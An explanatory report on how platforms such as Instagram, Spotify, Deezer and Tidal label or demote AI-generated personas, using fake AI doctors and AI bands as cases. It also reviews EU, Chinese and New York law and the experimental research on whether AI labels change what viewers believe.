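# Disclosure labels and algorithmic demotion as responses to synthetic personas

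## What is a synthetic persona, and how do labels and demotion act on it?

A synthetic persona is an account or profile whose public identity (face, voice, name or life story) is AI-generated and does not represent a real person. On social media and music services, such personas model clothes, give medical advice and release albums, some to audiences in the millions. A platform that does not want to remove them has two main tools. A disclosure label is a notice to viewers that a profile or post is AI-generated. Algorithmic demotion uses ranking or recommendation to show an account or its posts to fewer people, which lowers the account's reach (the number of people to whom the platform shows its posts).

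In 2026 Instagram and Spotify each combined labels and demotion, but in different ways. According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, Instagram has a label-or-demote rule, under which a persona keeps its reach if it is labelled and loses it if it is detected without a label. Spotify has a label-and-demote rule, under which it labels a persona and also removes it from recommendations by default.

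### Where the definition draws the line

Spotify and Instagram both look at who appears to be behind the account, not how much AI went into the work. Spotify describes its badge as "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Instagram's label is for profiles where the featured person "was generated or substantially created with AI", and Net Influencer reports that creators who use AI to edit photos or help with captions don't need it. A persona can be synthetic even when a human does some of the creative work, as with Xania Monet, a singer with an AI-generated face. Telisha Jones, a lyricist from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and generates the music with a tool called Suno.

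An openly fictional character falls outside the definition when nobody could take it for a person. For example, Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, exempts AI-animated soap operas about quarrelling fruit from its labelling demands (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Virtual influencers are harder to classify because they look and behave like human creators, even when their makers are open about what they are. The best known is probably Lil Miquela, a fashion and lifestyle figure with about 271,000 YouTube subscribers.

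*Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) partly answers the question of how many viewers know that a virtual influencer is artificial. It analyzes 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers, including Lil Miquela, and three human ones with similar subject matter and subscriber counts. A language model sorted the comments by topic. Artificial identity came up in 18.4% of comments on the virtual influencers and 0.5% of comments on the humans, so a good part of the virtual influencers' audience has noticed. The rest may know and not mention it, or may not know, and the comments don't show which. It seems safest to still count an openly virtual influencer as a synthetic persona, but one that deceives relatively few people.

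The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es followed 25 AI-generated "doctors" on Instagram. Its report *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) says that 64% were selling products with supposed health benefits. One account started with videos of a lemon in a white coat, then switched to a doctor with Asian features, and now shows "Dr. Marlon Campbell", who has African American features and promotes a brand of dietary supplements. Within about six months, the account went from an openly fictional lemon to Dr. Campbell, a synthetic persona.

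The clearest example in music is The Velvet Sundown, a generative AI project that posed as a human band. According to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), it gained millions of streams within weeks in the summer of 2025, and its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, the playlist Spotify compiles for each user.

Synthetic personas are easy to confuse with automated accounts that have no invented person behind them and with deepfakes of real people. The standard example of the first is the spam networks that filled Facebook with "Shrimp Jesus" pictures in 2024. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes how these networks chased engagement and later sent users to scam sites or pages full of advertising. A profile label has no false identity to correct on such accounts. Full Fact's *Revealed* documents supplement sellers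 who made deepfakes of actual academics and doctors, including the nutrition professor Marion Nestle. The victims of those videos can complain, and a platform can compare the fake with the real person, but an invented doctor has no real counterpart who could complain or be used for comparison.

### Three complaints

Objections to these accounts usually mix deception about identity, false content and low quality. The full headline of Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation of 232 Facebook accounts with more than 81 million followers, combines doctors, "AI slop" and misinformation. These problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others. The Velvet Sundown misled listeners about who was playing, without telling them anything false about the world. A licensed physician can recommend a useless remedy under a real name. A picture of Jesus made of shrimp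 may be low quality without making a false claim.

False identity does the most damage when it leads people to believe false content. "Dr. John Valentine", an AI avatar in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers, advised people to soak their feet in hydrogen peroxide before bed to reset their immune systems. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, spoke to Taylor Coffman, a health writer who had tried to talk a relative out of believing this. The relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not". This is only one anecdote, but in it the invented credential was the relative's reason for trusting the claim. A label could take the credential away, but viewers would not learn from it that the foot bath is useless, and someone could read the label and still follow the advice.

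Low quality is the vaguest of the complaints. Weedon and colleagues found no agreed definition of slop, the usual word for low-quality content, and the definitions they review repeatedly overlap with the other two complaints. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator uses honesty to distinguish expressive slop, which is overtly artificial and usually labelled by its maker, from deceptive slop, which has no such signposting. Chantal Shaib and colleagues at Northeastern University asked professional editors to annotate news articles and answers to questions, and linked their judgments to how useful, accurate and well written a text was. The accuracy criterion overlaps with the complaint about false content. Shaib's group also found that existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce the editors' judgments, which is a problem for any platform that wants to demote slop as such.

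The question of whether a face belongs to a real person has a definite answer. Spotify relies on this when it says that it can make "a clear determination" about identity, whereas the many uses of AI in music form a spectrum. The platform may still fail to find the answer.

### What a label marks, and who applies it

A profile label marks the person shown as AI-generated, while a post label marks a single image, video, track or text. The difference caused confusion in January 2026, when a soul singer called Sienna Rose had three songs in Spotify's Viral Top 50 and listeners began to doubt that she existed. The rival streaming service Deezer said it had tagged most of her albums as AI-generated, and TechRadar's *We think it's vitally important to be transparent with listeners* took this as confirmation that the singer herself was an AI product.

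Deezer's tag was a post label based on traces that music generators leave in the audio, so it could not show whether Rose was a real person. A real woman who generated all her songs would get the same tag, and some listeners believed Rose was doing this. The BBC's *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026) listed strong signs that she was not real (no concerts, at least 45 tracks in about ten weeks) but allowed that everyone might have got it wrong. If so, she would be a false positive, a real person whom others had wrongly classified as synthetic. Conversely, a synthetic persona can post a genuine photograph, which should not get a post label.

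Labels reach the screen by three routes:

- The creator declares the content or the profile.
- The platform reviews an account and applies the label itself.
- Software reads a signal in the file. Some AI tools write a standard marker into what they produce, and Meta puts an "AI info" label on a post when its systems find a marker showing that AI created the content.

Checking files for markers is easy but misses some AI content. Meta notes that not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it, and TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026) adds that people can remove the markers. The method also suits posts much better than profiles. A marker can show that a generator produced a video, but not that Dr. Campbell never went to medical school. A profile label therefore needs either an honest creator or a platform willing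 to make a judgment.

A label's wording and placement also matter. Instagram's earlier profile label read "AI creator", which, as TechSpot points out, could describe a real person who makes things with AI. With that earlier label, Social Media Today reported, a post marked "AI info" showed only that mark and not the account's label. Someone scrolling past would have learned that the picture was synthetic, but not that the person was. Many viewers see a persona in a feed and never open its profile, so they will miss a label that appears only there. Spotify also shows its badge in search results and beside tracks in playlists.

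### How demotion cuts views

A recommender first gathers candidate posts for each user, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user already likes. It then scores the candidates, typically on predicted relevance or engagement, and shows the highest scorers. A platform can demote posts at either stage. It can withdraw an account's recommendation eligibility, which means the account's posts are no longer candidates for people who do not follow it. It can also lower a post's score, so that the post appears further down, where few people scroll.

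Instagram and Spotify both demote a persona by making it ineligible for recommendation. Its followers still see it, as does anyone who looks for it. NPR explains that Spotify users can now reach such a persona only by following it or searching for it.

How much reach a persona loses through demotion depends on where its audience comes from. An account that gets 90% of its viewers through recommendations could lose up to 90% of its reach, while one with a loyal following might lose very little. The AI doctors seem to rely heavily on recommendations. Maldita.es found that several had more than 200 times as many views as followers, and concluded that they could not have drawn so many views without the recommender. The ratio alone does not prove this, because views add up over time. An account with 200 videos would reach the same ratio if every follower watched each video once. Better evidence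 comes from a single video by a "doctor" Huang about dissolving kidney stones with coconut water. It passed 49 million views, when the 25 accounts together had about 3.6 million followers, so it is very unlikely that most of those views came from followers.

When a recommended post draws comments from strangers, its predicted engagement rises and the platform recommends it to more people. Maldita.es saw the fake doctors offering rewards to people who commented. A persona that becomes ineligible for recommendation loses the immediate views and also the further recommendations that comments from those viewers would bring.

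### Reach times belief

The two tools act on different parts of one product:

**people deceived = people reached × share who take the persona for human**

Demotion reduces the first factor, the number of people who see the persona, and a label reduces the second, the share of viewers who take it for human. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a persona reaches 1,000,000 viewers and deceives 60% of them, or 600,000. A label that corrects 40% of those deceived leaves 600,000 × 0.60 = 360,000 people deceived. Demotion that cuts reach by 70% leaves 300,000 × 0.60 = 180,000. Using both leaves 180,000 × 0.60 = 108,000.

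All this assumes that the platform knows which accounts to act on. The detection rate is the share of synthetic personas that the platform correctly identifies. If it is one half, the undetected personas still deceive 600,000 people each, and the average number deceived per persona is much higher.

| Response (illustration) | Deceived per persona, all found | Average per persona, half found |
|---|---|---|
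| None | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Label only | 360,000 | 480,000 |
| Demotion only | 180,000 | 390,000 |
| Label and demotion | 108,000 | 354,000 |

Let *R* be reach, *h* the share of people reached who take the persona for human, *c* the share of those people whom a label corrects, *d* the fraction by which demotion cuts reach, and *p* the detection rate. The average number of people deceived per persona with both labels and demotion is then *R* × *h* × [1 − *p* × (1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*))]. Setting *c* or *d* to zero gives the result for one tool alone.

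Demotion reduces deception more than the label here only because 70% is more than 40%. The formula treats the two tools alike, so swapping the percentages would swap the results, and which is larger in practice is an empirical question. If a platform fails to detect half the personas, an average of 300,000 people would still be deceived even if it deleted all the others. If it labels the half it detects, the average is 480,000. Finding and labeling the other half would lower that to 360,000, about the same as the 354,000 it would reach by adding a 70% demotion to the personas it has already found.

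The detection rate in the formula also assumes that all personas have audiences of equal size. Real audiences vary enormously, so a platform that checks the biggest accounts first can cover most of the reach while missing most of the personas. Spotify is starting with artists above a set audience size.

Some of the other simplifications may matter more. The product counts the people fooled but not how much each is harmed, although a patient who trusts Dr. Valentine has more to lose than a listener who imagines that The Velvet Sundown has a drummer. It also leaves out the harm done by false positives. It assumes that the people who still see a persona after demotion are as easily fooled as those who no longer do, but the remaining audience is mostly followers, who might be fans in on the joke or the firmest believers. Finally, it holds belief in the undetected personas at 60%, although labels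 on some accounts may make the unlabelled ones look more genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, and if it is large, the label-only average of 480,000 is too low.

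## Which platforms label, which demote, and which do both?

Instagram and Spotify have rules about the person a profile presents to the public. Most other platforms have rules about the image, video or track, and these affect a synthetic persona only through what it posts. At the start of December 2026 the main rules were these:

| Platform | What carries a label | What happens to reach, pay and access |
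|---|---|---|
| Instagram profiles, since 31 August 2026 | Profiles that feature an AI-generated person | Detected profiles without the label lose recommendation eligibility; labelled profiles keep it |
| Instagram and Facebook posts, since 2 December 2026 | Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio | Detected posts without the label lose eligibility, and so do accounts that repeatedly leave it off |
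| Spotify artists, since mid-September 2026 | Artists whose public identity is a photorealistic AI-generated person | No recommendations by default, even for artists who disclose; royalties apparently unchanged |
| Deezer tracks, since 2025 | Tracks that Deezer detects as fully AI-generated | No recommendations; no royalties for fraudulent streams |
| Tidal tracks, under a June 2026 policy | Tracks that Tidal identifies as fully AI-generated | No royalties; removal from 9 December 2026 |
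| YouTube videos, since 2024 | Realistic AI-generated or AI-altered video | No loss of reach for carrying the label; a separate policy withholds ad income from mass-produced videos |
| TikTok and Pinterest posts | Realistic AI-generated posts on TikTok, AI images on Pinterest | Viewers can choose to see fewer of them |

### Instagram made reach depend on the label

Instagram began with an optional label and no penalty for leaving it off. In May 2026 it invited people who post mainly AI-generated content to mark their accounts "AI creator". The label appeared in the account's bio and beside its posts in the main feed, Reels (short videos) and Explore (suggested posts). MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* reported the company's promise that choosing the label would not affect recommendations. An operator who wanted viewers to mistake a persona for a human had no reason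 to use it. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* remarked that a company serious about building trust could require the label or limit the reach of accounts that declined it.

On 31 August Instagram started throttling. It renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and tied it to recommendation eligibility. Net Influencer, Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule* and iGeeksBlog's *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles* between them give the procedure:

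1. A creator whose profile features an AI-generated person turns on the label in the profile settings. The profile's distribution does not change.
2. If the creator leaves the label off and Instagram detects the persona, Instagram notifies the account.
3. The creator can open Account Status, a page in the app, to see whether the profile has become ineligible for recommendations.
4. To get eligibility back, the creator either adds the label or appeals through Account Status. A successful appeal makes the profile and its posts eligible again.

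The penalty covers Reels, Explore and suggested posts in people's main feeds, but the profile itself can stay active, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. It applies to operators who hide that a persona is AI, and they can end it by changing one setting. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* notes that lower reach hurts a creator's efforts to earn from the account, so the demotion may also cost money, though this is not a separate sanction. The appeal may be the weakest part of the procedure. In a study publicised by the London School of Economics, pole-dancing creators who had dealt with Account Status over other restrictions criticised it as opaque and ineffective.

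Instagram's August rule did not apply to most AI content. Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, pointed out that Instagram was not cracking down on other kinds of slop. Shrimp Jesus pages, for example, did not have to label themselves.

On 2 December Meta extended the approach from profiles to individual posts, on Facebook as well as Instagram. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as tougher enforcement of an existing requirement, which is accurate for video and audio. Meta already required labels on realistic AI video, songs with AI-generated vocals and reels with a realistic AI voiceover, but its help page exempted still images. A persona that consisted entirely of photographs of an invented model therefore needed no post labels. *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled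 Realistic AI Content* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the new rule adds photorealistic stills and took effect immediately.

Much as with profiles, Meta tells the creator when it has limited a post's reach, and the creator can then disclose the use of AI or request a review. Harrison Dupré adds that accounts that keep posting unlabelled AI content will no longer be recommended to new people at all, and that images with only minimal edits need no label. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson expects more false positives. Facebook is also replacing its own "AI creator" tag with "AI-generated Page", for pages whose posts feature an AI-generated person.

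Instagram's profile label, like the old label, does not appear on a post that already carries an AI label, Outlook Business reports. Since December, realistic AI posts must carry an AI label, and nearly everything a synthetic persona publishes is a realistic AI post. Unless Instagram has changed how it displays the labels, people in the feed will see only the post label from a persona that obeys both the profile and post rules. This may not matter much for a portrait, since a viewer who learns that the image is AI-generated can guess that the person is too. But a viewer who sees the same label on a video of a doctor giving advice might reasonably suppose that a real doctor used AI to make it.

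### Spotify demotes personas that disclose

Spotify announced its AI Persona badge on 11 August 2026. It applies to artists whose public identity "represents an AI-generated photorealistic human", so a cartoon band does not need one. Spotify judges this by the profile's name, picture and header, and by any album artwork that depicts the artist.

An artist can self-disclose by turning on a setting in Spotify for Artists, the service's profile management tool, and then receives a badge that reads "AI Persona". Spotify also looks for personas itself, starting with artists above certain audience thresholds. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new 'AI Persona' badge* reports that Spotify uses human reviewers and "AI investigative tools". If Spotify concludes that the identity is AI-generated, the badge's details read "Likely AI Persona", so listeners who tap the badge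 can see that the artist did not disclose this.

Spotify notifies the artist when it applies a badge. The artist can appeal the badge or confirm it, and confirming changes "Likely AI Persona" to "AI Persona". If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision, and it may look at the profile again if the artist later changes the name, picture or biography.

PPC Land (2026) observed in August that Spotify had not published the audience thresholds, the standard for deciding an appeal or the time an appeal takes. Spotify also had not said whether a successful appeal restores recommendations, which Instagram's procedure does specify. PPC Land also raised the case of a real performer whose profile pictures are synthetic. Under the definition, this performer should not get the badge, because the profile represents a real person, but a reviewer who has only the pictures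 to go on could easily apply it by mistake.

Self-disclosure changes only the wording of the badge. Spotify keeps artists with either version out of its editorial playlists and its automated ones, including Discover Weekly, Release Radar and Radio, except for listeners who show intentional interest, for example by following the artist. Personas also cannot get Verified by Spotify, the check mark for human artists. Royalties seem to be unaffected, at least as PPC Land reads the announcement, so a persona that already has devoted listeners can keep earning from them.

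Spotify's reasons help explain why disclosure does not restore a synthetic persona's reach. The company cited listeners who dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated, and a label alone would answer that complaint. But Spotify also said that its programming is "focused on elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". That is a preference for human musicians, which disclosure cannot satisfy.

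With the previous section's invented numbers, a persona that deceived 600,000 people would still deceive 360,000 after labelling itself on Instagram. If Instagram caught it unlabelled and its operator refused to add the label, it would deceive 180,000. Under Spotify's rule, it would deceive 108,000 whether or not it had disclosed. So under a label-or-demote rule, a persona that complies can deceive more people than one that refuses. This happens whenever demotion reduces deception more than the label does. With real percentages, the result could be reversed.

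Badges began to appear in mid-September, as planned. In a statement on 20 October, Spotify said it had labelled thousands of artist profiles and called itself the only major streaming service to label AI-generated artist identities. According to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), the rollout was still gradual in mid-November, and some listeners could not yet see the badges. The labelled profiles show that the rule is in use, but the detection rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many personas Spotify hosts.

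The same statement includes a much larger number, 75 million removed tracks, that has little to do with the badge. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026) puts the two together in its headline. But according to Music Business Worldwide, Spotify gave that figure in September 2025, almost a year before the badge, for removals during the preceding twelve months. Those removals came from a separate spam system. A Spotify representative quoted in Tubefilter (2026) says Spotify tags spam tracks and takes them out of recommendations, and removes the egregious ones from the service. By October it had taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations. This system can flag human uploaders, and a persona with carefully made songs can pass it and still get the badge.

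### Platforms that act on the content

Other music services examine the recording. They also impose different kinds of sanctions. Demotion makes a track harder to come across, demonetisation stops payment for it without changing its visibility, and removal makes it unavailable even to listeners who want it.

Deezer both labels and demotes. Since 2025 it has tagged tracks that its software identifies as fully AI-generated, and it keeps them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. PPC Land reports that Deezer also demonetises these tracks, while Music Business Worldwide reports that it withholds royalties only for streams it considers fraudulent. Under the narrower policy, the uploader behind a synthetic persona still earns money when real listeners play its songs.

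Tidal started with demonetisation and is moving to removal. In June 2026 it set out a policy of tagging fully AI-generated tracks and paying no royalties on them. Listeners could filter these tracks out but could still play them if they wanted to. On 24 November Tidal announced that it would begin deleting them on 9 December and reject new ones, while still accepting music made with AI assistance. Bonifacic (2026), in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, puts the expected number of deletions at 29 million. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) reports that most of the flagged songs went unheard, so the effect on listeners will depend on the minority that had an audience.

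Two other services do less. Qobuz announced in February that it would tag AI-generated tracks and remove those it found impersonating artists or manipulating streaming numbers. Apple Music introduced tags in March but relies on record labels and distributors to declare the AI content, so a persona whose operator doesn't disclose the AI use would get no tag.

Visibility also depends on the charts, which streaming services do not control. In July a coalition of the three major record companies and several independents proposed that a recording made with AI should enter the official charts only if it is "substantially human-made", was produced lawfully and is not suspected of having manipulated streams. IFPI, the recording industry's international body, has begun to apply these principles to the charts it runs. An AI-generated hit excluded from the charts loses a form of publicity that no platform's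 recommender provides.

Spotify's badge rule is about the artist's identity and Tidal's removal rule is about the music, so the two platforms can treat the same artist in opposite ways. A real woman who shows her own face but generates all her songs with AI needs no badge on Spotify, but Tidal would delete her tracks. A synthetic singer fronting music by human players would get the badge on Spotify and could stay on Tidal. Xania Monet's AI-generated face fits Spotify's definition, but Tidal's treatment of her would depend on whether a song counts as fully AI-generated when a person wrote the words and Suno produced the sound.

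Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose that they used AI to make or meaningfully alter realistic scenes. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced a more prominent position for the label on long videos, directly below the player. The company has said that disclosure does not by itself limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money.

YouTube's "inauthentic content" policy makes mass-produced and repetitive videos ineligible for ad income, whoever appears in them. The name, which replaced "repetitious content" in July 2025, is misleading for anyone interested in personas, because a carefully scripted virtual influencer can qualify for ad income while a channel with a human presenter can be excluded. The policy demonetises videos for low quality, but it does not tell viewers who is real or remove the videos from recommendations.

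TikTok and Pinterest both use labels and leave part of the decision about demotion to viewers. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated content, and in November 2025 it announced a slider that lets users ask for more or less of it in their feeds. Pinterest labels images it identifies as AI-made or AI-modified, and in October 2025 it introduced a setting for seeing fewer of them in categories such as beauty and fashion. The people who use these controls are probably the ones who already worry about AI content, and a person who has never suspected that Dr. Valentine might be artificial has little reason to look for the setting.

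### Which labels the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that it covers AI systems and content that reach the EU, so it also matters to operators elsewhere who have a European audience. Article 50 divides responsibilities between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems for anything except personal, non-professional activity.

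Providers must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. They must also make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is one, unless that is obvious. This duty would cover a persona that answers its fans through a chatbot. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. For clearly artistic or fictional works, the deepfake disclosure can take a form that does not spoil the work. Fines for breaches can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

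Only the marking duty was delayed. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the marks, while the deployers' duties began on time.

Article 50 does not clearly require a label on a synthetic persona. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A fabricated video of the nutrition professor Marion Nestle easily fits that definition, and the European Commission says that audio built to mimic a real artist's voice does too. An invented doctor resembles no existing person, and it would be a stretch to argue that a realistic clinic or consultation makes the video a deepfake when the false part is the doctor. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines of 20 July treat the question in general terms and do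 not settle the case of an AI-generated artist portrait. The duty to disclose also falls on whoever uses the AI system, not on the platform that hosts the result. Instagram's profile label and Spotify's badge therefore go further than Article 50 clearly requires.

China gives platforms a much larger role in labeling. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata (information stored with the content). Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms must also check for it themselves. If a platform finds a hidden label, it marks the post as AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user has declared the content, it marks the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of generation, it marks the post as suspected.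 These grades resemble Spotify's distinction between "AI Persona" and "Likely AI Persona", but they apply to posts rather than to the people shown in them.

New York's law on synthetic performers applies only to advertising. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The platform that carries the advertisement does not have this duty. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation meant to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognisable as any identifiable real one, which covers the case that the EU's definition of a deepfake seems to miss. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is little money for an account with millions of views.

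A video in which "Dr. Marlon Campbell" promotes a supplement brand to people in New York probably counts as an advertisement, so its maker would have to disclose that Campbell is synthetic. The law would not cover a video in which "Dr. John Valentine" recommends a hydrogen peroxide foot bath but has nothing to sell. None of the three laws requires a platform to demote either of them.

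## Do labels change what people believe and whom they trust?

The worked example in the first section assumed that a label corrects 40% of the people a persona would otherwise deceive. A label corrects only people who notice it, understand it, believe it, remember it and apply it to the persona. If each of these five steps succeeded for 80% of the people who reached it, the label would correct 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the people the persona would otherwise deceive.

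Most of the research tests labels on single posts, images or articles, with participants who know they are in a study. It is still the best available guide to the real number, and it suggests that 40% is probably too high.

### Noticing the label

Most experimenters make sure that participants see the label. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, showed people mock social media posts with one of ten label designs and excluded anyone who incorrectly answered a question about the label's content. This is reasonable for comparing designs, but it removes the people on whom a label would fail in practice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, acknowledge a similar problem with their own experiment, since people can easily ignore a label in a real feed. Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026),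 in *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures*, cite several older studies in which subtle disclaimers on retouched photographs often went unnoticed.

Eye-tracking measures this more directly. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 240 faces, half real and half AI-generated, for four seconds each. Each face had either no label or a small one in the bottom right corner ("Made with AI" or "Made by a human"), and participants had to look away from the centre of the face to read it.

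The label did not change how soon people first looked at the image, but they made about 4% more fixations (pauses of the eye) when an AI face had a label. Fixations on labelled faces were also about 5% shorter. The researchers interpret this as a change in how people explore a face. But they counted fixations anywhere in the image, including the corner with the label, so some of the extra ones may come from people reading the label. Participants also had their heads on a chin rest, and they had to judge after every face whether AI had made it, which gave them much more reason to look in the corner than someone scrolling through Reels would have.

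### What people take the label to mean

The wording of a label affects what people think it covers. Gamage and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Epstein and colleagues, in which participants connected the term "AI-generated" with AI-made content more consistently than they did other terms. It worked poorly for identifying misleading content, where "Manipulated" and "Not real" worked better. So a platform has to choose between describing where something came from and warning people that it may mislead them. Instagram's "AI-generated profile" and Spotify's "AI Persona" describe origin.

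Some people read more into a label than it covers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, captioned a news image as AI-generated. One participant concluded, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." The article was a real one from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, reports that Altay and Gilardi found a similar assumption behind people's scepticism about headlines with an AI label. A listener who saw Spotify's badge on Xania Monet's page could easily make the same mistake and conclude that no human had written the songs, although Telisha Jones wrote the words.

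A longer label might prevent such misunderstandings. Chen and colleagues tested labels with three levels of detail on 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The basic label identified the image as AI-generated. The moderate one added a description of the image and the name of the AI model, and the most detailed one also warned that the image might not represent real events. On five-point scales, participants rated the most detailed label about 0.7 points clearer than the basic one, 1.1 points more informative and 0.5 points more trustworthy.

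They did not find the images any less believable, though. Every AI image in the experiment had a label, so the results cannot show whether even the basic label affected belief. Participants found AI-generated landscapes, animals and portraits 0.45 points more believable than AI-generated protests, police and robot troops. Robot troops are easy to doubt, but the result is still a little discouraging for persona labels, because portraits were in the more believable group.

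### Whether people believe it

People tend to believe a label when they see one. Gamage and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to one of the ten designs or to a control group without labels. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered each of eight images. All ten designs raised this rating. The most effective, a plain "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image, raised it by 0.445 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The average rating with that label was 3.5, between neutral and fairly convinced.

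The choice of design mattered much less than having a label at all. Among people who saw labels, the design explained only about 0.6% of the variation in belief. Participants most trusted a detailed label that did not mention AI and was based on Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. Two other designs did more to convince people that an image was AI-generated. A platform that picks a label users like and trust could therefore lose a little of the label's effect on what they believe.

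Four of the eight images were real, and the researchers put the same labels on them. The main comparison pools the real and AI images, so it measures how far people accept a label, not whether labels make their judgments more accurate. If people accept wrong labels about as readily as right ones, a false positive could do a lot of damage. A real singer with a "Likely AI Persona" badge would have to persuade listeners that Spotify had made a mistake.

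### What readers remember

Gamage's participants judged each image as they saw it. Adena and colleagues waited until people had finished reading, and got much weaker results. They gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Each picture appeared either without a caption or with one giving its source. Afterwards, participants had to answer yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated.

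| Picture | Answered "AI" without a caption | Answered "AI" with a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 47.2% | 42.9% |
| AI image | 45.8% | 51.6% |

Without captions, people said the real photograph was AI-generated about as often as they said it of the AI image, so they were more or less guessing. Nearly half still misidentified the AI image when a caption gave the answer. Participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, so inattention to the article doesn't seem to explain the errors.

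These figures allow a rough estimate of *c*, the share of deceived people whom a label corrects. The caption reduced the share of people who took the AI image for a real photograph from 54.2% to 48.4%, so it corrected about 11% of those who would otherwise have been deceived (5.8 / 54.2). With only about 700 people in each group, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 1% to 20%. If *c* were 11%, the example persona that deceived 600,000 people would still deceive about 536,000 with a label, compared with 360,000 under the original assumption.

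The experiment does not show which step failed. Some readers probably never looked at the caption, others may have forgotten it, and a few may not have believed it. A small caption under a news photo is also easier to miss than a label next to an account's name, so 11% could be too low for a profile label. But many people spend far less than 90 seconds on a post, so it could also be too high.

### "AI-generated" does not mean "false"

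When people notice a label, they often treat it as information about accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested this with the best sample, 3,861 randomly selected British adults. Most experiments in this area rely on volunteers from online panels. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

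Labeling the article as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, although the text was the same. The label had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on people's general concern about misinformation.

Even the label's effect on perceived accuracy may be partly due to unfamiliarity with generative AI. Wang and colleagues gave a random half of the sample a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The results imply that the label lowered the article's accuracy rating by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and only about 0.08 among those who had. At the time, 53% of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If familiarity reduces the label's effect, that effect has probably become smaller since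 2024.

In a science-communication experiment by Teng and Zhang, AI labels lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones, where a small loss would have been welcome. This made it harder for readers to tell the two apart.

LeeYouk describes another experiment, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims that the images illustrated. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, much as Teng and Zhang found. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) report in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* that Li and Yang put an AI label on AI-generated misinformation and on human-written content, and found no significant effect on accuracy or credibility ratings. Labels therefore made false claims more credible in one experiment, less credible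 in another, and had no clear effect in a third. The evidence that labels make accurate content less credible is more consistent, though the losses are small where their size is known.

Part of the explanation may be that people react to the idea of AI before they look at the content. Mitrevska and colleagues describe one such theory, the MAIN model, in which a cue such as an AI label brings to mind whatever the viewer already believes about machines. A viewer who thinks computers are neutral might trust the post more, while one who associates chatbots with invented facts might trust it less. This would explain why labels can raise or lower credibility, but not why the direction would depend on whether the post is true, as Teng and Zhang found.

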